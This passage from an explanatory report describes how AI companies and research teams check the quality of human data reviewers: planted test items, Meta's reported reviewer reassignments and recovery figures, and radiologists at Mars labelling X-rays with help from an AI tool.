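Even in open-ended tasks, some errors are clear-cut. A developer can test whether reviewers are reading carefully by planting a made-up quotation in an essay or a contradiction in a summary and checking whether they catch it. This wouldn't show whether the reviewers have good taste.

### What companies and research teams do

AI laboratories and data suppliers have published little about how they test their reviewers, but Meta's account is unusually detailed. Besides using blind review, Meta places unannounced test items in the normal work queue. Regular testing led the company to reassign reviewers more than 70 times. After investigations into falling quality, reviewers went from catching 58% of failures to 80% on one product, and from catching 24% of knowledge gaps to 81% on another. Those figures describe recoveries from bad periods, so they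 probably overstate the benefit of routine testing.

Some research teams use parts of the same approach. In *WhoSaidIt*, for example, an expert settled the disagreements between the annotators' first judgements and the model's labels.

The radiologists in the study by Fogliato and colleagues worked for Mars, a pet healthcare company that was already using the AI tool to help radiologists label new X-rays for AI training. Errors that a radiologist accepted could therefore enter the data for later models. At the time of the study, Mars was still considering whether to show the AI's findings from the start or only after the radiologist had answered.
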